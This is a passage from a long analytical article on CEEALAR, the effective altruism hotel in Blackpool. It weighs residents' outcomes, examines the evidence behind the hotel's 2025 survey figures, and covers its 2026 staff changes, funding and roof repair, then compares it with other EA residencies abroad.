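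But the two residents were starting a national branch of a course that already worked elsewhere. CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, says it created the ML4Good courses and that others have repeated them a dozen times around the world. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who designed the programme, lists three courses in France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany.

The hotel therefore deserves less of the credit, but still some. The course had already spread across two borders and might well have reached Britain through someone else. It is less likely that the same former banker or technology worker would have co-founded the international organisation without the hotel, and a grant for 18 courses in 18 months suggests that the founders have expanded it quickly. Two six-month stays would have cost £7,500 at the £625 a month that the hotel quoted in late 2023, or nearly £10,000 based on its accounts.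 The stays were worth their cost if the meeting in Blackpool brought ML4Good's expansion forward by even a few months.

### Chris Leong and the French podcaster

Chris Leong turned towards AI safety while living at the hotel in its early years, and the hotel later used his work as an organiser in Australia and New Zealand as one of its main examples for funders. The hotel says he would otherwise probably have taken a corporate job, which matches his own account in 2019.

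In a November 2025 comment on the hotel's appeal, Leong argued that it would learn more by trying structured programmes than by continuing with open-ended stays alone. He warned it against merely copying MATS and said he wanted it "to be even more ambitious". His continued interest in AI safety supports the hotel's claim that his change of direction lasted. How much good that change did depends on what the people he has organised would have done without him, and the hotel has published nothing on that.

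The podcaster's story is the most striking and the hardest to check. In its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR quotes a former resident who might otherwise "still be editing videos for toxic online business courses" and now hosts what they call the largest French-language podcast on AI safety. The hotel doesn't name the host or the podcast, so readers can't check its audience or whether it began during the stay. "Largest" may also mean little if there are few such podcasts. With a name and a listener count, this could be one of the hotel's better cases, because the resident describes a clear alternative and the work is public.

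The hotel chose these examples as its best stories. Looking at the best cases first is reasonable because hits-based giving depends on exceptional results, but some of 200 ambitious people would have done well wherever they lived. The hotel's managers would have to look at everyone who stayed to find out what it added, and in 2025 they published three figures that seem to cover everyone.

### The 2025 figures

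CEEALAR's appeal of 20 November 2025 reports 66 residents so far that year, up 36% on the year before. It also reports that productivity was 106% higher than in the counterfactual and that 89% consider the hotel more impactful than an EA Global conference.

The number of residents is the most reliable figure, but the 36% increase is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against 2024, when the hotel was short of money and barely half full for much of the year. The increase implies about 49 residents in 2024. The increase over 2023 was 10%. The number of residents also rises when people stay for less time, even if the hotel provides no more months of work.

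CEEALAR gives the other two results in a single line, without the number of respondents, the response rate or the question wording. The 89% could mean 59 of the 66 residents or 8 of 9. If it was 8 of 9, the margin of error would run from about 57% to 98%. The hotel's earlier surveys omit similar details.

| Year | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.2 times as much work as without the hotel | 15 of the 19 residents surveyed, who would have done the same work anyway |
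| 2023 | 80% working in effective altruism | Former residents who replied, number not published |
| 2024 | About 80% estimated that they were significantly more productive | Guests, number not published |
| 2025 | 106% more productive | Not published |
| 2025 | 89% considered the hotel more impactful than EA Global | Not published |

The comparison with EA Global would be of little use even with a full set of answers. The conference lasts a weekend and a stay usually lasts months, so it would be surprising if most people got more out of the conference. Some residents may never have attended EA Global. Donors need to know which does more good for the same money, and residents who have paid for neither are in a poor position to judge that.

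The 106% gain in productivity is close to what residents reported in 2019, when they said they did 2.2 times as much work, a gain of 120%. The hotel may have been doubling people's output for six years, but residents made both estimates in much the same position, so any bias in the first could easily recur in the second.

The reported gain also depends heavily on how people express it. In 2019, residents' estimates of their weekly hours implied a gain of only 38%. Later testimonials vary just as widely. Two residents, Alexandra and Ouro, were both delighted with their stay. Alexandra, who stayed for a month, thought she had gained at least eight productive hours a week, which would be 25% for someone who now works 40. Ouro doubted that half as much work would have been possible anywhere else.

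An average can hide that variation. Suppose nine of ten respondents report a gain of 20%, and the tenth, who would otherwise have been working in a shop with a few hours a week left for research, reports a gain of 880%. The average is 106%. The hotel may have been far more valuable to the tenth person than to the other nine, and it exists to help such people. But a donor who read only the average would think that a typical resident had doubled their output. Publishing the median or all ten answers would prevent that mistake.

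### Why residents' estimates run high

CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report*, the survey it was using by April 2026, has a likely source of bias. It asks residents to respond before they leave, and its opening page explains that their answers provide "the evidence we need to secure continued support". CEEALAR adds that funders rely on the survey to show "with clarity and honesty" that stays lead to measurable results. Someone finishing a three-month stay, for example, knows that favourable answers would help the staff who provided their meals, and may want to come back.

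Even a resident who tries to be objective has to guess what they would have done without the hotel. People often come when their work is going badly. One resident, Lauren, was unexpectedly between projects. Most people in that position would find something else within a few months, but it is natural to compare a productive stay with the bad period before it. That comparison credits the hotel with a recovery that would partly have happened anyway.

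Surveys of former residents are also biased because those who stayed in the movement are easier to find and more likely to reply. Of those who answered in 2023, 80% were working in effective altruism. The operations manager's estimate earlier that year, which covered about 200 people, was "at least half". The two figures are compatible, but the gap is about what one would expect if people who had left the movement were not responding.

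The estimates are better evidence that the hotel helps residents work than of how much it helps. Residents have good reason to think that meals, quiet rooms and company help them, and Camille Berger, who stayed for a month, pointed to the lack of a silent workspace and motivated colleagues elsewhere. The estimates also cover only the stay itself, whereas the operations manager told Araujo that most of the impact comes from what people do afterwards.

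### Comparing residents with people who nearly got in

The hotel could learn more from following up applicants it refused than from another survey of those it accepted. Brendon, a commenter, suggested this follow-up in 2019. Applicants who only just missed out would be the most useful, because they should resemble the weakest successful applicants in ability and ambition. If the residents were clearly doing better two years later, the hotel could reasonably claim credit for much of the difference.

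The hotel's admissions rule makes such a comparison easier than it would be for most charities. The bar rises as the rooms fill up, so the hotel may accept one applicant in a quiet month and refuse another with the same score in a busy one. Those two people differ mostly in when they applied. The building work in 2022 allows another comparison, because the hotel took no new residents for about ten weeks that summer, and some people who had hoped to come may have gone elsewhere.

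Economists use similar methods to study research grants. Katay and Filep-Mosberger (2025) studied applicants from 46 countries to a large European Union research programme, and estimated that a grant raised a firm's sales and labour productivity by about 18%. Without a comparison of this kind, the estimate might have included growth that good applicants would have achieved anyway. They found no significant effect on employment. Smaller firms that were short of money tended to benefit more, particularly if their projects were long and risky. This is encouraging for the idea behind the hotel, though a company with a research grant is very different from a person with a free room.

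The main difficulty for the hotel would be its small size. Suppose that after two years 60% of the residents and 30% of the refused applicants were working in AI safety. The hotel would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the shares were 50% and 30%, it would need about 93. With 66 residents a year, of whom perhaps a third scored close to the bar, it would take two years to get enough residents for the first comparison and more than four for the second. The hotel would also need enough refused applicants who scored just below the bar, but if it is short of applicants, it may refuse mainly people who are clearly unsuitable.

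When borderline applicants compete for the last room, the managers could draw lots. This would be fairer than guessing that one has a 5% chance of success and the other 3%, and nobody could suspect the managers of picking the person who would have done well anyway. It would produce only a handful of cases a year, but they would be the most reliable ones.

Refused applicants have little reason to answer the hotel's questions, but the hotel could pay them £50 each to do so. For 84 people, that would cost £4,200, less than a four-month stay. The hotel also wouldn't need to ask about most things, because there are usually public records of jobs, papers and new organisations. Someone outside the hotel could look these up for both groups without knowing who had lived in Blackpool.

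It would also be better for an outsider to run the survey. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) summarises surveys of the British foundation's grantees and applicants by a separate organisation, the Center for Effective Philanthropy. Those surveys covered people's views of the funder rather than what they went on to do, but they show that a funder can survey applicants as well as those it supports. The hotel promised better measurement in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its latest plan is to contact former residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they leave. If it sent the same questions to people it turned away, it could compare the two groups' answers.

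## 2025 and 2026: new managers, a failing roof and a choice of model

The plan to contact former residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they leave came from Attila Ujvari, who took over from Colbourn as director in July 2025. Colbourn remained chair of the trustees. He explained on CEEALAR's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund that he wanted more time for his campaign to halt advanced AI, which he had come to see as the most important and urgent cause.

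Colbourn had directed the hotel part-time and unpaid for seven years, while Ujvari's post was full-time and paid. Ujvari grew up in Hungary and lived in the United States for 16 years. According to CEEALAR, he had led healthcare and personnel teams for the US Army and later worked in operations, product management, a youth charity and start-up mentoring. None of these jobs was in AI safety, but the hotel's critics in 2019 had complained more about its management than about its scientific expertise. CEEALAR wanted him to reorganise its finances, staffing and IT, find new partners and donors, and turn the residency into an "impact incubator".

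One reader welcomed the appointment because everyone outside the movement to whom they had mentioned the hotel saw the choice of Blackpool as a sign of real commitment. Effective altruism had become known for spending lavishly in London and the Bay Area. In 2019, a member of the hotel's staff had feared that the choice would instead lower the movement's standing. Both the reader and the staff member were relying only on impressions.

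### Four months of money and an unsafe roof

At the end of August 2025, the trustees thought the hotel could pay its running costs until the middle of 2026. In CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24*, they credited a large grant received earlier in 2025 but did not name the donor. On 20 November, the managers told forum readers that they had about four months of funding left, enough to last only until March.

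They didn't explain the change, but a planned increase in spending could account for most of it. Their 2026 budget was £270,000, or £22,500 a month, so four months of spending would come to about £90,000. Spending in the year to October 2024 was about £13,800 a month, according to the Charity Commission's figures. At that rate, £90,000 would have lasted until early June.

The new budget was 63% higher than spending in that year. It had to cover a director's salary, new programmes and more space for residents. With 20 people in the house, it comes to £1,125 per resident per month.

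The most urgent expense was the 19th-century building's original roof, which the managers said was at risk of collapse. They asked for at least £30,000. Paying that from reserves would have used nearly six weeks' running costs when the hotel had only four months' worth left.

In the same appeal, CEEALAR put its funding gap for 2026 at £330,000 and described this as about 90% of its projected budget. These figures don't fit a £270,000 budget, 90% of which is £243,000. They imply a budget of about £367,000, but even with the roof added, the total is only £300,000. The managers may have included money to build up reserves, since they wanted at least 18 months' runway by the end of 2026. At £22,500 a month, 18 months would cost £405,000, or £315,000 after subtracting the £90,000 in hand. That is close to the stated gap, but CEEALAR has never confirmed this explanation.

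Only 16% of the hotel's funding came from sources other than institutions. The managers wanted to raise this to 30% through hackathon sponsors, paying guests and donations from former residents. On a budget of £270,000, this meant another £37,800 a year. Raising it all from former residents would take 38 to 76 of them every year, each giving the £500 to £1,000 that the appeal suggested. Guests paying £30 a night would bring in about the same amount if they filled three or four spare rooms all year, though the hotel would also have to feed them.

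### What the managers planned for 2026

The largest new programme planned was a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people from policy, technical, legal and operations backgrounds. It would offer mentors, expert talks and some time for unplanned collaborations. The managers also planned two hackathons of one to two weeks each. Hackathons usually last a weekend, but a venue with bedrooms can run longer ones cheaply. Outside organisations would sponsor the two events and help choose the problems, and promising teams could stay on afterwards.

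The managers hoped to sign agreements with at least five partners, who might bring their own courses to Blackpool, lend teaching materials or send people who needed a quiet place to finish a project. In return, partners would get the first chance to hire or fund the hotel's residents, and could draw on what staff had learned from living with them. This could help someone with little on their CV, but a resident's behaviour at home could then affect their chances of a job as well as their next extension.

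The follow-up surveys were part of a larger plan to measure results, including the cost of each outcome. In 2019 the managers had warned against judging the hotel by output per pound. The new managers offered to calculate a similar figure to show funders what their money achieved.

### Programmes or open stays

The managers said they didn't know how to divide their effort between structured fellowships and open residencies. They asked readers to vote in a poll and explain their answers.

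The best argument for structure was that some residents need it. A commenter called gergo thought the need depended on how self-directed a person was. Someone already working full-time on a project would gain little from a programme, but a younger person trying to change career could gain a lot. CEEALAR agreed, and suggested programmes for recent graduates, career changers, new founders and researchers finding out whether independent work suited them. It also admitted that with too little structure "some residents drift without making progress". The hotel was set up to help much the same people, so the managers were conceding that free board and company had often not been enough.

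They also had a financial motive, because funders find a fellowship easier to evaluate than open stays. The managers compared this with pitching to venture capitalists.

SecularSquirrel, the forum user who had objected that there were already plenty of fellowships, thought that giving in to this pressure would undermine the hotel's purpose. The user believed no other place in the movement had room for researchers whose ideas would take months to show results, or for people who needed time to work out what to do. SecularSquirrel also mentioned career changers who can't afford three months on an unpaid fellowship. That is a good reason to keep subsidising living costs, but the hotel could subsidise them for fellows too.

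SecularSquirrel's alternative was to keep costs low and take in as many people as possible. Some would waste their time, but a larger group was more likely to include a few exceptional successes. If each resident has a 1% chance of achieving something outstanding, a hotel with 66 residents a year has a 48% chance of at least one such success, and a hotel with 132 has a 73% chance. This works only if the additional residents are as promising as the others, but the hotel was already short of good applicants.

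CEEALAR's managers thought the way to attract better applicants was to make the building more comfortable, because a merely functional house would put off people used to higher standards. They also needed more common space before they could take many more residents. SecularSquirrel cared most about how many people the hotel could support on a given budget, and both improvements would reduce that number because they cost money.

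Sasha Cooper, the former trustee, argued for doing both. He wrote that the hotel could run programmes on a regular cycle, but that running only programmes would lose much of the value it added. He also worried that the managers were planning around the assumption of an AI catastrophe within a few years, which he considered a minority view even in the movement. He accepted that they might have to do what funders would pay for to stay open, but urged them to keep the option of changing course later.

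The managers replied that they would keep open residencies and remain "roughly cause-neutral". Five months later, according to its application page, CEEALAR reserved subsidised places for work on existential risk, which includes more than AI but excludes most work on global poverty or farm animals. Cooper's concern that the hotel would narrow its focus was therefore reasonable, even if the managers never adopted the short timelines he attributed to them.

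The choice was less stark than it appeared in the poll. With about 20 residents in a building for 30, the hotel had room for ten fellows without turning anyone away, but it lacked staff time and money. Cooper noticed that he and Chris Leong, who favoured structured programmes, had voted near opposite ends of the scale although their reasons were largely compatible, and he doubted that the managers would learn much from the poll.

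### Whether to copy MATS

Leong's one reservation was that the fellowship might become a "knock-off MATS". Ujvari said he didn't want to duplicate existing programmes either. He suspected that they had left some needs unmet but had not yet done the market research to confirm it.

gergo saw nothing wrong with duplication. If people could create a second MATS of the same quality by snapping their fingers, they surely would. MATS had recently received a grant of more than $30 million, by gergo's recollection, so a newcomer would not be depriving it of money it needed. gergo pointed to career advice, where several organisations had grown up alongside 80,000 Hours, the movement's original careers service. Leong answered that these had each found their own niche, such as helping people in mid-career. gergo thought their work still overlapped, and that having twice as many would be useful because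 so many talented people remained out of reach.

This argument depends on funders having more money than good programmes to spend it on, as gergo acknowledged in a footnote. If MATS had been short of money, gergo would usually have preferred to give the next dollar to MATS. Funders had been generous to MATS, but the hotel was four months from running out of money. Copying a successful programme would help only if the hotel could also persuade funders that the copy was good.

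Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, said he was pleased to see more programmes like his own and offered "resources and accreditation" to anyone who wanted to launch "MATSxBlackpool". Accreditation would have helped funders judge the fellowship and employers judge its graduates. It might also have brought in the expert supervision that critics had wanted since 2018. Ujvari replied that this was exactly the kind of partnership he was looking for, and promised to contact Kidd the following week.

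No joint programme had been announced publicly by early December 2026.

### What had happened by December 2026

Roofers repaired the building in April and May 2026. Torben, who took over CEEALAR's operations on 6 October, reported that the work cost £35,264, £7,264 more than the managers had budgeted. Once the roofers opened up the old roof, they had to rebuild parts of the walls, and they also fitted four extra roof windows.

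The hotel's Manifund page had a target of $150,000 but closed with $7,201 (about £5,500) from 18 donors, which would have covered less than a sixth of the bill. Some of that money was given before the appeal, because CEEALAR had reused a page from 2023. Six donors, who had given $1,483 in total, had commented on the page before anyone mentioned the roof. The hotel's general funds covered the rest of the bill.

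The other results are harder to establish, because the managers who made the plans had nearly all left by the autumn.

| Plan for 2026 | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|
| A three-month fellowship for 10–15 people | No sign that it ran |
| Two hackathons of one to two weeks | A four-day hackathon in September, organised by another group |
| At least five partnership agreements | No sign of any |
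| Follow-up of former residents | No published results |
| At least 18 months' runway | Within reach if a large grant arrives in full |
| 30% of funding from non-institutional sources | No published figure |

In April, the application page offered open residencies and stays for paying guests. *Grantee Residency*, a listing on effective altruism's main website, was classed as a "fellowship" in May but described the same open residency. The only sign of a programme was that applicants might have to wait for a decision while CEEALAR matched them with a cohort. Torben's autumn update didn't mention a fellowship. A three-month course could have run over the summer without appearing in these sources, but CEEALAR would have had good reason to publicise it.

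Both pages described a community of 15 to 20 people, which is half to two-thirds of the hotel's roughly 30 places and still short of the trustees' 80% target. There is no later figure. CEEALAR was still a registered charity under the same name in May, and Torben also used that name in the autumn. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* listed the same three trustees in June, with Colbourn as chair.

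The executive director left in June, less than a year after Ujvari had started, and two more employees left in September. Torben called it "a near-complete change of our team" and blamed the handover for the late news about the roof, but did not explain the departures. In 2023, an earlier operations manager wrote that the hotel's serious failures had mostly hurt staff rather than guests, and that burnout was a recurring problem. It is unknown whether that happened again in 2026.

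Such turnover is particularly damaging to a plan to track people over two years. Someone who moved out in January 2026 was due for follow-ups in July 2026, January 2027 and January 2028. The director left just before the first of these, so new staff would have to continue a survey they hadn't designed, of people they had never met.

The hotel's finances improved just as the team was breaking up. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $885,000 for CEEALAR, about twice the funding gap in the November appeal and four times the hotel's largest previous grant from SFF. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) had not listed the hotel among its recipients, though it included $289,000 for MATS.

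Of the $885,000, $646,000 doesn't depend on other donors. At the exchange rate in the November appeal, that would pay for about 22 months of the 2026 budget. But the money has only been recommended, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned in 2025 that Jaan Tallinn might not complete every grant. The hotel may also have spent some of it already. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who have first received a speculation grant, and in 2025 it counted these early payments towards the recommended totals. An early payment could explain how the hotel, which had enough money to last until March, bought a roof in May and stayed open into the autumn. Torben didn't say where the money had come from.

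The remaining $239,000 is a matching pledge. Torben wrote that SFF would match donations "2:1" until 30 June 2027, which presumably means $2 from SFF for every $1 donated. If so, other donors would have to give $119,500, nearly 17 times what the Manifund page had raised, for SFF to pay the full amount. SFF pays only if those donations arrive, whereas Colbourn admitted in 2023 that most of his own matching money would probably reach the hotel anyway.

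SFF introduced matching pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on it, and in 2025 it gave applicants who chose them a better chance of funding. The hotel also wanted to depend less on SFF, but the grant is so large that it may increase that dependence. Even if individuals gave the full $119,500, they would provide only 12% of the combined $1 million, less than the 16% share that the managers had wanted to nearly double.

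## Other houses and residencies

Colbourn hoped that other people would copy the hotel, and in the 2018 announcement imagined a chain of similar hotels around the world, perhaps under an umbrella body called "EA Hotels and Low-cost Living". Eight years later, the closest copy on record is a second house in Blackpool, which Colbourn also set up. Other people have run residencies, but most lasted only a few months and the ones with known costs were much more expensive.

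Colbourn's main inspiration was the Chelsea Hotel in New York, where many artists lived without paying rent. He credited it with producing art worth billions of dollars, and hoped that a start-up founded in Blackpool might give shares to his own hotel, as painters had given the Chelsea their pictures. But the Chelsea was in Manhattan, close to the galleries and publishers that made its residents famous.

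He found few working examples closer to his own plan. Newspeak House in London gave rooms to fellows working on technology and democracy, but they largely had to provide for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism once managed group houses in Oxford for its staff and volunteers. Running the houses took up valuable time, so it stopped when the local community was big enough for people to find their own housing. A few members of the movement were living cheaply in South-East Asia but had no shared base.

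The most ambitious idea was a hub near Geneva for at least 100 people working on existential risk, with apartments, sports facilities and a children's play area. Its proponents thought there was too little evidence to justify going ahead. Colbourn hoped his Blackpool hotel would provide some, and that people might start there and move on to Geneva.

### A burst of residencies in 2022 and 2023

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose Future Fund supported the hotel, started the trend. FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) offered up to six months' housing in the Bahamas, where the exchange had its headquarters, along with flights, an office and $10,000. The $10,000 was about nine times the spending money in Colbourn's original budget over six months. Applicants had to be working on an EA project already, so the programme was not for newcomers looking for a first chance.

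Residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar followed within about a year. In 2023 Cavendish Labs, a new research organisation in rural Vermont, invited people with a technical background to live there and work on AI safety or preventing pandemics.

| Place | Who paid | Cost per person | Who could apply | Length of stay | What came of it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpool, since 2018 | Colbourn, then mostly institutions | Just under £1,100 a month in 2025 | People with their own project; since 2026, subsidised places only for existential risk | Six weeks to a year | Papers, career changes, help for ML4Good | Open in autumn 2026 |
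| Bahamas, 2022 | FTX | No published total | People already doing EA work | Up to six months | No published results | FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 |
| Prague, 2022 and 2023 | Donors, then partly participants | No published total; €880 a month for a desk in 2023 | In 2022, people with a project or planning one; in 2023, mainly teams | Up to three months, then ten weeks | At least 25 residents and 300 visitors in 2022 | Unclear after 2023 |
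| Mexico City, 2022–23 | An unnamed grantmaker | About $2,600 to $2,900 a month, without flights | EA members who could work remotely | About four weeks on average | 102 participants | Ended in January 2023; an AI fellowship followed |
| Zanzibar, 2023 | A technology executive | No published figure | People working on Africa's most pressing problems | Three months | 18 residents; plans for two new groups | Ended |
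| Vermont, 2023 | No donor named | $1,500 a month, plus food and housing | People with a technical background | Any time from June to December | No published results | Unclear |

The Mexico City organisers gave the fullest accounts. They spent about $333,000, including $59,000 on flights, and put the cost without flights at $602 per person per week. That figure is consistent with 35 people living in the house for all 13 weeks, the number planned in the announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship*. But 102 people staying about four weeks each would fill only 31 places on average, which would raise the cost to about $670 per person per week, or $2,900 a month.

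In the same year, the Blackpool hotel spent about £820 a month per resident, or roughly $1,000. Mexico City is cheaper to live in than London or San Francisco, but the organisers rented a residence and a separate office in one of its most expensive districts. The residence alone cost over $1,100 a month per person. They also spent about $30 a day per person on food, roughly nine times Colbourn's 2018 budget, although the programme provided only breakfast and lunch.

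Cavendish Labs chose Vermont partly for its low cost of living, but its stipend alone was worth about £1,200 a month, more than the Blackpool hub was spending on a resident's room, food and share of the staff. Epistea is behind both the Prague residency and Fixed Point, the building that hosted it. A desk with lunch at Fixed Point cost about £765 a month at 2023 exchange rates. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* explains that the price reflected the cost of running the house, with discounts for students and people on unstable incomes.

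A cheap location alone therefore does not make a residency cheap. Blackpool's low costs also depend on the charity owning the building, shared cooking, small stipends and residents who accept these conditions.

### What the residencies achieved

The organisers mostly counted activity. In Mexico City they reported 714 new connections, at $466 each, compared with $225 at a regional EA conference. They argued that people who live together for weeks form closer ties than people who meet at a conference, which is plausible, but they didn't show that the ties led to anything. One participant thought they should check eight months later whether the local community had benefited. The same participant calculated that the money could have employed eight community organisers in Latin America for a year. An organiser replied that they hadn't had to choose between the two, because there was funding for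 both at the time.

Prague's first season was larger. *A New Model for Global Community Building* (Kotíková, 2023), a set of notes on a talk by the season's organiser, lists 27 residents who stayed for an average of nine weeks, more than 70 events, and four rationality workshops with 137 participants. The residents worked on subjects from animal welfare to AI safety, and some had no fixed project. The season was close to the Blackpool model but had far more visitors. There is no comparable list of what the residents finished.

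The Zanzibar residents worked on their own projects in the morning and usually had three hours of talks and discussions in the afternoon. *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar*, an article from the newsletter EA Lifestyles, reports plans for a local group and a pan-African one. In the article, the facilitator describes the new town where the residents stayed as "the perfect compromise", but a participant commented that the town was arguably what residents had disliked most.

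### Cheap towns and expensive centres

Colbourn guessed that living in London cost about four times as much as in Blackpool, with Manchester in between. He would consider a hotel in Manchester if enough people wanted one. He thought a resident in London would cost about as much to support as an employee of a good charity, apart from overheads and taxes, and so would need to be about as productive. Because Blackpool was cheaper, a donor could risk supporting someone less proven there.

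The later estimate is that Blackpool costs half as much as London, or about £6,600 for six months compared with £13,200, so living in London has to provide at least £6,600 of extra value. If the main benefit is a better chance of getting a job, and the first year of work in that job is worth £60,000, London would have to raise the resident's chances by 11 percentage points to justify the extra cost, assuming nobody else could do the job. But the employer would usually hire someone else instead. If the resident is only 20% better than the next candidate, the gain is £12,000, and London has to raise the chances by 55 points.

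Being near employers is therefore worth much more to the resident than to the donor. Access to mentors is a better reason to pay for an expensive city, because good advice can improve a resident's work without taking a job from anyone else. This is particularly true for beginners, who are least able to tell whether they are working on the right problem.

Mentors don't have to live in the same town all year, though. Epistea planned "seasons", a few months when many people come to one place. For the second season, Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* listed seven provisional mentors for 20 to 30 residents. Someone could also study in a cheap town for four months and then spend two in London. At the costs above, that would come to £8,800, a third less than six months in London.

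Cavendish Labs, in Vermont, was another compromise. It pointed out that its site was less than three hours from Boston, and a founder called it a "relatively low-budget alternative" to the Bay Area. A researcher could visit Harvard or MIT for the day but would rarely meet anyone there by chance.

Some people can't move to the expensive centres because they can't get a visa. *AI Safety Hub Serbia soft launch* announced free desks, with priority for citizens of countries such as Russia and China, who could work in Serbia without a visa. Mexico City's organisers also chose a country that was relatively easy to enter. Blackpool is cheap, but Britain's immigration rules apply there, and Cavendish Labs warned that it probably couldn't take anyone who needed sponsorship to work in the United States.

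One financial advantage of an expensive centre is that more of its users can pay. In the period to January 2026, Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, earned about $100,000 a month from memberships, private offices and outside fellowships, and spent about $130,000 a month. It provides desks rather than bedrooms, so its members still have to pay San Francisco rents. The Blackpool hotel relies mainly on institutions, because most of its residents have little money.

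### One founder with a building

The lack of copies could simply mean that few people are willing to buy a hotel and give it away. The best evidence is a failed attempt in Berlin, where a former Blackpool resident planned a house with 15 to 25 bedrooms in 2022, modelled on the hotel and with Colbourn as an adviser. A suitable building would have cost about €1 million in the surrounding countryside and up to €12 million in the centre. The founders planned to rent instead, and estimated that the price of the Blackpool hotel would cover one to four years' rent.

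A fall in cryptocurrency prices then reduced their starting capital, leaving enough for only eight to ten bedrooms. They gave up after FTX collapsed and another group opened Aurea, a shared home in Berlin. Aurea occupied two flats 200 metres apart and covered its costs from residents' rent, so it didn't need a rich founder or a grant. But it couldn't help people with no income or savings.

Colbourn's second house also supports this explanation. In October 2025, *Pause House, Blackpool* (Colbourn, 2025) offered residents a free room, vegan food and, if they needed it, £50 a week. In return, they had to spend at least 20 hours a week campaigning for a halt to the development of advanced AI. The offer was as generous as the original hotel's but much narrower in purpose, and it again relied on his money.

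A rich backer isn't enough to keep a residency going, however. FTX was far richer than Colbourn. Daniel Yu, the head of the African technology company Wasoko, paid for the Zanzibar residency, but there is no sign that it ran again. Colbourn instead put his money into a building, which then added very little to the cost of each room, so it was much cheaper to carry on after the initial enthusiasm had passed.

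### Running the household

Housework and administration have also discouraged people, as happened at the Oxford houses. In her talk, Kotíková described launching a programme, an organisation and a building at once, four months after deciding to do it, with one of the three always neglected. She advised other organisers to set up invoices, cleaning rules and conduct policies in advance, and to take breaks, because looking after a house full of newcomers is emotionally tiring. The Berlin founders concluded that two people could hardly manage a project of that size.

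This is a better explanation for why organisers burn out than for why there are so few houses. Ordinary group houses are common in the movement, and their residents manage to cook and clean. The work becomes a serious obstacle when a few staff have to do it for a changing group of 20 people while also selecting residents and raising money. Colbourn's original terms gave much of that work to the manager.

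### Fixed programmes and FTX's money

Several organisers moved away from open stays. In its plans for the second Prague season, Epistea (2023) asked for teams of three to five people, each with a defined project and a result to present after ten weeks. Funding for travel, housing and salaries was possible but no longer guaranteed. In Mexico City, organisers went on to run an AI Futures Fellowship, according to *Coworking space in Mexico City*. The Serbian hub had enough money for three months of office space and would add housing only if it received more money.

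All this is consistent with funders preferring programmes, but none of these organisers said a funder had demanded one, and Prague's residents had asked for more guidance themselves. The most direct evidence is second-hand, from the Berlin founder, who had heard that the movement's main funders were suspicious of Blackpool's free stays. The founder thought charging rent might make it easier to get a grant.

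The timing suggests a simpler cause, the loss of FTX funding. Prague's organisers decided in May 2022 to go ahead, partly because they saw a chance of funding from the FTX Foundation. By November FTX was bankrupt and the Future Fund's team had resigned. MIT Media Lab (2022) noted this when it withdrew a student fellowship that the fund was meant to pay for. Mexico City cancelled its public events, while Zanzibar, which had a different donor, went ahead as planned. FTX's money had made short residencies in attractive places look affordable, and few organisers could replace it.

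But this can't explain why nobody copied the hotel between 2018 and 2021, or after its funding recovered in 2024. The remaining explanation is that too few people want to live in such a place. Colbourn wrote in 2018 that the hardest part of any such project was getting people to move. Prague and Mexico City had no trouble attracting visitors, but most came for a few weeks to a city they already wanted to see. Participants in Mexico City rated their satisfaction with the choice of city at 95% and with the house at 65%. The Blackpool hotel offers much longer stays for less money but still had empty rooms in 2026, and a second hotel like it would have to compete with it for residents.
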